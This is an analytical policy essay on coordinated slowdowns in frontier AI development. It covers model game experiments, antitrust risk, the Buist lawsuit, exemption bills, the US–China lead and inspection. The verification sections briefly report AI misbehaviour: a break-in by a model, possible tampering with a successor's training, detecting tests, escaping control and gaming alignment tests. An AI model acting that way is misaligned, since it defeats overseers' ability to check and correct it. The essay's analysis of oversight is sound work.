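In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself (*Humans Are More Diverse*). The team included both researchers from the human study and recorded 60 players per model. In the first five rounds, people chose the safe option 44% of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 83% for GPT-5 nano. Claude Sonnet 5 chose it 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 67%.

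For five of the models, the researchers also published rates at each level of risk, based on 20 players per level:

| Safe choices at a maximum risk of | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 87.7% | 84.9% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 42.3% | 50.4% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 27.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 19.9% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16.2% | 29.2% | 37.4% |

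The Gemini models responded to the risk much more than people did, while GPT-5 nano hardly responded. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round at the lowest risk (10%) and in almost none at the highest (90%). This is close to the best joint strategy for two identical players, because they earn slightly more by both being unsafe than by both being safe at the lowest risk, and far less at the highest.

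Individual models also played much more uniformly than people did. When Pham and colleagues sorted players by style, 99% of GPT-5 nano players fell into a single cautious group, compared with 39% of people. About half the people started aggressively and then tended to match their opponent. GPT-5.4 nano played safe as often as people did, but its patterns of play were different.

These results are weak evidence of how companies would behave, or even how the strongest current models would, because none of those models took part. The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. Telling a model to play as a risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In a separate check, a small open-weight model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.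 Language models would be a cheap way to test pledges and penalties, but the results could depend on which model the researchers chose and how they described its role.

### When other people bear the risk

In all these games, a setback destroys the unsafe player's own earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. Han and colleagues tested setbacks that also destroyed the safe rival's earnings, and the results of a short race hardly changed. But a safe firm that has lost to an unsafe one earns only 0.6 per round, so a setback takes almost nothing from it. No version of the model includes harm to people outside the race.

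Counting harm to outsiders can reverse the finding on over-regulation. At a risk of 20%, two unsafe firms together earn 123.2 per round and two safe firms earn 102, a difference of 21.2. The unsafe firms can expect 0.4 setbacks between them, so the harm exceeds their gain if each setback costs outsiders more than 53. A setback costs the firm itself 77, so a compulsory safety rule is worthwhile if outsiders lose more than about 70% as much as the firm.

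The same change weakens the case for voluntary pledges. At 20%, both firms would refuse to pledge because racing pays them more, no matter how much it might harm others. Penalizing every unsafe firm would then give the better result. So the warning about over-regulation applies best to failures that mainly hurt the company responsible, such as a product that customers abandon.

A legislature could keep the pledge and still account for the harm to outsiders by making refusal expensive. For example, it could require any firm that refuses to pledge to buy insurance against the damage it might do to other people. At a risk of 20%, each firm gets 10.6 more per round by refusing than by pledging, so a premium above 10.6 per round would make both firms prefer to pledge.

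## Whether the firms may legally agree to slow down

A joint pledge to develop AI safely, like almost any deal that could end a race, is an agreement between competitors. Antitrust law protects competition, so courts are suspicious of such agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI may each legally slow down on their own, but if they promise each other to do so, a court could decide that they have formed a cartel.

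### How a pause resembles a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal per se, which means competitors can't defend them by explaining their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

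Antitrust law usually treats an agreement to limit output like price-fixing, because it has much the same effect. If the only two bakeries in a town agree to bake a third fewer loaves, bread will become more expensive even if they never discuss prices. Felstead warns that a court could see a coordinated AI pause the same way, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

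It isn't certain whether the firms may legally agree to slow down. Felstead takes the rule against competitors agreeing to limit output from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football games. The Supreme Court stated the rule but didn't apply it, because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some things. It used the rule of reason instead, and the NCAA still lost. AI companies would find it harder to claim the same exception, since they already sell AI without agreeing on how fast to develop it.

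### Why danger may not be a defense

Under the rule of reason, the companies would want the court to count safety as a benefit, but the precedent is discouraging. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and that judges couldn't make an exception for every industry whose products might be dangerous.

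The argument for pacing is that competition between AI companies is dangerous, which is very close to the argument the engineers lost with. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the second reason is weaker than it looks. The scale of the harm is a better argument, but to accept it, a judge would have to decide how dangerous AI is, which the companies and the president's advisers disagree about.

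An agreement is more likely to be legal if it leaves each company free to race. For example, the two firms could develop a common test for dangerous capabilities and each decide alone what to do about the results. OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a joint evaluation in 2025, but it covered only models they had already released, and unreleased models matter most for controlling the pace of development. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention.

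### Which designs are riskiest

Felstead compares the legal risk of several versions of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme. The last column of the table covers how well each version would restrain a firm that wanted to race.

| Design | Antitrust risk | Reason | Would it restrain a firm that wanted to race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm pauses separately | Low | There is no agreement | No |
| Each firm has its own contract with the same auditor | Medium | One firm's failed test stops the other firm's work | Yes, if the auditor can order a pause |
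| The firms sign a mutual agreement | High | Competitors directly limit their output | Yes, if the penalties are large enough |

The common auditor is legally safer than a mutual agreement because the two companies promise each other nothing. But separate contracts don't rule out a conspiracy. Five large publishers each signed their own contract with Apple to sell electronic books, and the courts still found that Apple had organized a conspiracy among them to raise prices. If Anthropic accepted the auditor only on condition that OpenAI did too, a court might treat the two contracts as one agreement. Any pledge that takes effect only once every competitor has signed could face the same problem, although that condition protects a firm from slowing down alone.

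Nearly every feature that would make a deal work would also add to the firms' legal risk. Felstead points out that commitments, notices, verification and consequences for cheating would all help prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. In the original payoff table, a contract needs a penalty of more than 3 to stop a firm from racing. A written penalty of that size would be excellent evidence for anyone suing the two firms. If the deal is illegal, a court won't enforce the penalty, so the firms take the legal risk without getting a binding contract.

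The companies could instead watch each other and slow down without promising anything, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. American courts generally don't infer a conspiracy just because rivals behave alike. They look for further evidence, such as conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone. A slowdown would therefore look most suspicious in a prisoner's dilemma, which is also where the firms most need an agreement. Neither firm gains by slowing, whatever its rival does, so if both slow down, a judge has some reason to suspect a deal. In a stag hunt, each firm wants to slow once it sees the other slowing, so both could slow down without a deal.

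A promise that one company makes on its own can also become an agreement later. Felstead's example is the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it. The rival would presumably have to accept the assistance, and the two companies might then have an illegal agreement to restrict output.

### What a lawsuit could cost

Customers as well as the government can sue over a joint slowdown, and customers who win collect treble damages, which are three times what they lost. Suppose 50 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a jury finds that the slowdown made the service worth 5% less. Each subscriber has lost $12 a year, or $600 million in total, so the damages come to $1.8 billion for each year of the slowdown. The plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies involved.

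Tripling the damages can be enough to prevent a deal. In the original payoff table, slowing together raises each firm's payoff from 4 to 10, a gain of 6. If the slowdown costs each firm's customers 5, a successful suit costs the firm 15. A 40% chance of losing in court would then cancel the firm's gain on average, because 40% of 15 is 6. With ordinary damages, the firm would pay at most 5, so it could sign even if it was sure to lose, as long as the court didn't also order it to end the deal.

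Antitrust law makes a firm pay for the harm that slowing down does to its customers, and customers who sue don't have to subtract what they gain by avoiding a catastrophe from their damages. But liability law may make the same firm pay very little for the harm that racing does to everyone else, as the earlier example of bankruptcy showed.

The threat of an antitrust suit can deter the companies from cooperating even if they would win. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may prevent collaboration that is demonstrably beneficial. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of distillation, which Chinese companies allegedly use to copy American models. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google,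 testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter it. This is good evidence that the fear is real, since all of them would profit from stopping the copying. It is harder to tell how much the law discourages a joint slowdown, because the companies have commercial reasons to avoid one anyway.

### The waiver request and the lawsuit

When Amodei proposed pacing in September 2026, he recognized the antitrust problem. He wanted the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman welcomed a federal framework but wrote that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin work on giving the public confidence in its safety.

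Altman's and Amodei's positions are closer than they seem. Altman had already promised to admit embedded evaluators, which OpenAI can do without coordinating with anyone. Amodei was also thinking about later steps, in which the companies would coordinate. A waiver that covered only conversations between the companies might not protect a resulting agreement to slow down.

The administration was unsympathetic when AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" implies that the companies wanted protection from competition, which is also what Sacks meant by a cartel. Yet the administration had pledged in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. It apparently objects more to companies cooperating on a slowdown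 than to their cooperating to protect America's lead.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and they seek treble damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. The case appears to be at an early stage, with no reported ruling on whether such an agreement exists or would be illegal.

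The plaintiffs rely on public statements by the companies' leaders and on press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance, and they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (complaint quoted in Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The confirmation came from Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who said the company's work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs don't accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns, and after *Professional Engineers* they may not need to.

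The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew coordination was legally risky, and that going ahead anyway shows intent. The first point is fair, but a company can worry about the law without having broken it. If courts regularly treated such requests as evidence of guilt, careful companies would stop asking for permission.

The plaintiffs' larger problem is that the public statements contain few terms. According to Constantin, Musk posted only "Dario is right," which doesn't commit SpaceXAI to a speed, a date or a limit on computing power. The companies did make a common commitment to admit evaluators, but that doesn't restrict output. The plaintiffs must also show that the alleged agreement harmed them, which is difficult if the companies kept racing. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs, because it might lead a court to let them demand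 records of what the companies discussed in those weeks.

The suit may affect what the companies do even if it fails. As far as anyone outside can tell, Anthropic's training delay in November was its own decision. But the plaintiffs could present it as Anthropic's part of the September bargain, and a similar delay at OpenAI would strengthen that claim. OpenAI's lawyers therefore have a reason to advise against copying Anthropic's precautions, although Amodei's Race to the Top depends on OpenAI copying them.

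### Exemption, guidance or command

The government could remove the legal risk in three ways. They differ in whom they protect the companies from and whether they require anyone to slow down.

| | Antitrust exemption | Official guidance | Law requiring a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects against federal enforcers | Yes, if the firms meet its conditions | Usually, while the policy lasts | Yes |
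| Protects against suits by customers and states | Yes, if the firms meet its conditions | No | Yes, for what the law requires |
| Requires the firms to slow down | No | No | Yes |
| Who sets the pace | The firms | The firms | Legislators or a regulator |
| Who must act | Congress | The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission | Congress or a state legislature |

An antitrust exemption helps a private bargain the most. It would let the companies agree on a pace openly and check each other's compliance. An exempt agreement could also be an enforceable contract, with a penalty large enough to deter racing.

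Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would let competitors agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI in order to reduce certain risks. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version. The risks named in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) include losing control of an AI system and dangerous forms of autonomous self-improvement. The sponsors, however, promoted the bill mainly as a defense against foreign theft. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) emphasizes Chinese espionage, and the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce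 Bipartisan Bill* (2026) leads with distillation.

Representative Bob Latta had already offered an amendment in June that would have protected exchanges of information and assistance aimed at coordinating delays (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). The July bill explicitly protects the agreements themselves. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense bill earlier in the year. When the *Buist* plaintiffs sued in September, they noted that Congress had still not enacted an exemption.

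The July bill attaches several conditions to a joint slowdown:

1. The companies must notify the Justice Department in writing before they start, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction.
2. If anyone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the listed risks. Other purposes may account for no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did.
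3. The attorney general can still ask a court to stop the slowdown if it violates antitrust law and the companies can't prove this, or if it would probably increase the listed risks overall.

The second condition would make it hard for unequal firms to reach a deal. In the earlier example, a leader that expected 11 from the race refused to slow down unless the follower paid it. A payment in cash, computing power or shares might look like a way to divide the market, and the companies would have trouble proving that it served only safety. The exemption therefore works best for firms that are nearly level, as Anthropic and OpenAI are now.

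The third condition gives the administration a way to challenge a slowdown it dislikes. China's use of stolen or copied American AI is among the listed risks, so the attorney general could argue that a pause would worsen that risk by helping Chinese companies catch up. The government would have to prove this in court, but the companies might not risk a lawsuit.

Customers would have less protection than the list suggests. The companies would only have to notify the Justice Department, not get its approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. The bill would also keep the notice secret, so subscribers might never learn why their service had stopped improving. Members of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, argue in Just Security that abuse is highly unlikely because the companies bear the burden of proof. But that burden matters only if someone finds out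 about the agreement and sues.

Critics of an exemption think it would protect the wrong people. The law professor Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that collusion would weaken liability. That could happen in negligence cases, where courts often compare a company with its competitors. If the leading companies agreed on a low standard, each could point to the others as proof that it had been careful. Hanley and Rao also favor safety talks without an exemption. Lawyers commonly reduce the legal risk of such talks by fixing the agenda and forbidding discussion of prices or release dates, but the ban on discussing release dates would also prevent companies from agreeing to delay a release.

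### What official guidance can do

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, could explain which kinds of safety cooperation they won't challenge. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and several research groups asked the agencies to address AI safety. The agencies had issued nothing on the subject by August.

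Experts seem to prefer guidance to an antitrust exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from antitrust specialists about a joint slowdown. The most common view was that the companies need no exemption but that guidance would help. One expert recalled a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Others feared that Congress would write an exemption badly or fail to update it. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, so the answers aren't a representative survey. They are more persuasive, though, because most of the specialists opposed an exemption that would favor business.

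Guidance would be most useful for evaluations and reports of dangerous incidents, which are probably legal already, and less useful for an agreement about speed. The agencies can promise not to sue, but they can't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. The *Buist* plaintiffs could have brought their case whatever the agencies had written. The agencies also can't overrule *Professional Engineers*, and one of the Chamber's experts thought that decision might even prevent them from weighing safety against lost competition.

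The companies could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. Such reviews often take months, according to Just Security. A company that has just discovered a dangerous capability may not have that long.

Congress has dealt with a similar problem in cybersecurity. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies announced that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies remained unsure, so Congress passed an explicit exemption in December 2015. That took 20 months, which is quick for federal legislation but slow compared with the pace of AI development. The cybersecurity law is also an imperfect precedent, because sharing information about attacks doesn't require companies to sell less, as an agreement to slow down might.

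The older National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research from per se treatment and can limit damages to what the plaintiffs actually lost, but it excludes agreements that restrict output, a distinction Congress has usually made. Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow restrictions with a demonstrable link to safety, provided they are temporary and open to review. That would give customers more protection than the Schiff–Banks bill, which has no time limit.

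None of these American measures would settle whether an agreement is legal in Europe, where both companies sell their products. Constantin points out that the European Union abolished individual antitrust exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal protection for standards agreed among competitors covers sustainability. Companies must judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. European competition fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, compared with 3% under the AI Act, so a company could be fined more for agreeing to slow down than for breaking the law on AI safety.

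### Why a legal command is different

Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution. If a statute required developers to stop at a given level of capability, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, which "is plainly not a conspiracy among competitors". Section 1 prohibits agreements, and the statute would require Anthropic and OpenAI each to slow down without any agreement between them.

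The Supreme Court used this reasoning in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), when landlords complained that a city's rent limits amounted to price-fixing. They lost because the city had imposed the limits by itself, and the landlords had complied without agreeing with one another to do so. A waiting period that California set under SB 27 should be safe for the same reason. The argument also works in Europe, where the ban on cartels likewise requires some form of coordination between companies.

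The government, however, has to make the important decisions itself. California once required wine merchants to follow prices set by producers, without reviewing whether those prices were reasonable. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that this violated the Sherman Act, because the state had only lent its authority to private price-fixing. A state law requiring AI developers to follow whatever pace the leading companies chose could violate the Act for the same reason. The joint pledge that two firms might register under a state statute would have the same problem unless officials actively reviewed its terms.

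A mandate also shields the companies from antitrust law only for what it requires. If the law imposed a 60-day wait and the companies privately agreed on 90 days, the extra 30 would be an ordinary agreement between competitors. Carmakers have faced antitrust investigations over agreements about whether to go beyond emissions rules. So if the companies think the legal minimum is too low, they still take a legal risk by agreeing to exceed it.

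But antitrust law does let the companies negotiate over what the mandate should say. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, competitors may generally lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. The *Buist* plaintiffs don't object to the companies' asking for regulation or an exemption, according to Fortune. So Anthropic and OpenAI would take a serious legal risk if they signed a contract to wait 60 days before using each new model, but very little if they drafted a bill requiring the same wait and took it to Congress together. They couldn't agree to start waiting before the bill passed.

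## Whether a law can reach and check every developer that matters

Even if a bill like that passed, Anthropic and OpenAI would have reason to keep racing if a third developer could legally overtake them, or if either company could break the law undetected. A law can replace a deal only among the developers it covers, and only as far as officials can check their compliance.

### How far ahead the leaders are

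Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The first figure fits the public scores, which show Anthropic and OpenAI level and Google close behind. The second fits a forecast gentic.news attributes to him, that China would match Anthropic's Mythos model within 12 months. Nobody outside the companies can measure the gap between their unreleased models.

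A deal between Anthropic and OpenAI alone could therefore slow them by only a few months before Google or another American company took the lead. The others might join. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the head of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in publicly backing Amodei's September essay on the day it appeared. But they didn't agree on a limit, and a single company that stayed out could undo any deal among the rest. A federal law would cover all the American companies at once, and their closest competitor outside it would be Chinese.

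China is much further behind in computing power. In November Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models, yet Chinese models are only months behind, probably in part because a follower can copy. It can read what the leaders publish and train on their models' answers, which helps it catch up but doesn't help it get in front.

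### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose American developers are nine months ahead, the middle of Amodei's range. If a law stops all of them and China continues at the same pace, Chinese developers catch up in nine months. If the law instead halves the Americans' speed, they stay ahead for 18 months but make only nine months' worth of progress. Either way, the law delays American AI by nine months before the lead is gone. No other schedule allows a longer delay, because each month of delay uses up a month of the lead.

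A law can gain more time than that only if Chinese progress slows too:

| American speed | Chinese speed | Time until China draws level | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Unchanged | 9 months | 9 months |
| Half | Unchanged | 18 months | 9 months |
| Zero | Three quarters | 12 months | 12 months |
| Half | Three quarters | 36 months | 18 months |

If American developers slowed down, China's might too, even without an agreement, since they would have fewer new American models to copy. The United States could also tighten its controls on chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei now supports three bills on chips and thinks America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

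Gould and Bostock modeled a 60-day wait that would delay superintelligence by about four months, which the American lead could cover. But the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September is at least as long as the whole lead. He also wrote that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", but a year's delay could preserve that lead only if China slowed down as well.

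These calculations assume steady progress. If AI is speeding up AI research, the developers with the best models and the most chips would also be giving up the larger lead they would have gained by not slowing down.

### Whether a year would be enough

Amodei believes AI's risks depend mostly on how carefully people build it, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Lifland and the AI Futures Project think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, they conclude that reducing the risk that far probably requires an international agreement.

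They disagree about how quickly extra time makes AI safer. Suppose racing carries a 20% chance of catastrophe. If each year of delay removed 95% of the remaining risk, a nine-month delay would cut the chance to about 2%, and a full year would cut it to 1%. If each year removed only half, nine months would leave a 12% chance, and reaching 1% would take more than four years. A domestic law would be worth having in both cases, but in the second it would leave most of the risk.

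Amodei is optimistic mainly because current models are good enough to learn from. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas today's models offer endless insight into what can go wrong. This is a good reason to expect a year to be useful, but it doesn't show that a year is enough. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will make AI safe.

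*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives some support to the pessimists. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. If researchers can't yet measure the problem, they can't be confident that they will solve it within a year or that it will take ten.

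Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause, but his plan also ends with an attempt to coordinate with China. He has never explicitly said that a domestic slowdown would be enough. Lifland infers that he believes this from the limited discussion of other countries in the November essay.

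### The objection that China would not slow down

According to Kahn, Sacks argues that an American regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". Leavy (2026) took a similar view of Amodei's September proposal in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei had made much the same argument in January. Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that he considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible at the time, because autocracies would continue if democracies held back. He changed his mind because AI was advancing faster and the break-in at Hugging Face had alarmed him, but neither reason makes China more likely to cooperate.

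Kahn replies that some of China's AI rules are already stricter than America's, and that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. But the Chinese rules he mentions cover the labeling of data and AI-generated content and don't slow anyone down. The nuclear comparison is better, though safety rules for handling nuclear material didn't require the United States to stop building weapons while the Soviet Union caught up.

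The objection is strongest against a long slowdown. While their lead lasts, American developers can slow down and still be ahead, although their government may want to keep some margin. But a law could outlast the lead, because China might catch up sooner than legislators expected and Congress might take months to notice and respond. A statute could deal with this by borrowing a condition from Anthropic's safety policy, under which a delay ends once the company's lead is gone. The regulator would then need a reliable estimate of how good the best Chinese models are.

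According to Parekh, neither government seemed interested in a joint slowdown in September. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can help after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the two countries' official talks on AI to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. That makes sense even if an agreement looks unlikely, because each country would comply only while it could see that the other was complying too.

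### What an inspector would have to see

Outside testers have usually examined a model after training, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this isn't enough. The behavior that led to the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have caught it. A dangerous model might also do harm inside the company before release, for example by tampering with its successor's training. And models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is less reassuring.

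An inspector enforcing a limit on speed would need to see at least three things:

| What the inspector must see | How a company could hide it | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Split a run among data centers, or record it as product work | Logs of chip use, compared with electricity use and saved copies of the model |
| Internal models | Show outsiders only the version it plans to sell | Access to every version that staff can use |
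| AI's part in research | Describe research as safety testing, or keep poor records | Usage logs, interviews, and comparisons of work done with and without AI |

Large training runs are probably the easiest to check, because each one occupies thousands of chips for weeks. But inspectors also need to be able to choose which runs they examine. Suppose a company has ten large runs under way and breaks the rules in one. An inspector who examines one run at random has a 10% chance of finding the violation. If the company chooses which run to show, the chance is close to zero.

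The use of AI in research is the hardest to measure, and a waiting period depends on measuring it. Anthropic gave METR's researchers unusually good access for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the confidential evidence they saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

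In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. If a law used such a threshold to trigger a slowdown, lawyers could argue for months about whether a company had reached it. A fixed wait of 60 days would leave less to argue about, but the regulator would still have to find out whether researchers had secretly used the new model during the wait.

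Cotra thinks people are discussing verification before the science can support it, because companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outsiders to investigate open questions about risk and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Her objection applies more to the claim that a model is safe than to the claim that a company has stopped training it. A pause may therefore be easier to police than the rules Amodei, Altman and Brockman prefer, which let a company continue once its safeguards are good enough.

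### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have begun to carry out the promises they made in September. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced a first phase with four organizations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
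| Duration | Ongoing, for METR | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | For METR, about the same tools as Anthropic's own risk staff | What each assessment needs |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may speak to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What the company can remove from reports | Information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |

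Anthropic's terms for METR are the more generous. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account, reports that six METR employees have Anthropic laptops and desks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove material such as customer data and details of its models' design. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

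NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called OpenAI's arrangement much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's commitment. Goodfire is mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which he thought looked a lot like contract work.

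By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had limited its access during a safety pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The limits could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models might act against their users or whether the safeguards would catch them. The public knows about the limits because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the conditions of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential.

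Embedded evaluators were the best recent example of Amodei's Race to the Top, but OpenAI copied the announcement faster and more fully than it copied the practice. This is a poor result for Race to the Top, though OpenAI may still catch up, since it describes these assessments as a first phase.

Other developers have done less. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May, Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in letting METR test their internal models, and each company could approve which confidential evidence METR released. This testing was a single exercise rather than a permanent presence, and SpaceXAI did not take part.

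Evaluators' financial ties are another weakness. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company, but its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on it over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has more to lose than METR from a report that frightens customers.

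### What the White House Accord asks for

The closest thing to a common American rule on evaluators is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for each company to have internal controls, board oversight and an outside auditor or evaluator. It covers Google, Meta and xAI, which a deal between Anthropic and OpenAI would not. But the accord is voluntary and gives companies wide discretion over what the outsiders may see. OpenAI presented its pilot as fulfilling the accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible, but did not mention Altman's stronger promise. Apparently, both a permanent team with employee-like access and a six-week visit can satisfy the accord. A company that wants to do the minimum can therefore cite an official document in its defense, which may weaken the pressure to match Anthropic.

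*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president presented the accord as proof that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. If it did, the definition of an outside auditor would be the accord's most important provision.

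### A private auditor or an official with legal powers

A private evaluator sees only what the company agrees to show. It can complain in public, as Apollo did, and readers can draw conclusions when a company refuses to show something. They can conclude less if honest companies would often refuse too.

Suppose 20% of companies are breaking a limit on development speed, and 90% of those would withhold the records that prove it. If 30% of honest companies would also withhold such records to protect trade secrets, a refusal raises the chance that a company is cheating from 20% to only 43%. If only 5% of honest companies would, a refusal raises it to 82%. Narrow rules about what companies may keep secret therefore make a refusal stronger evidence of cheating.

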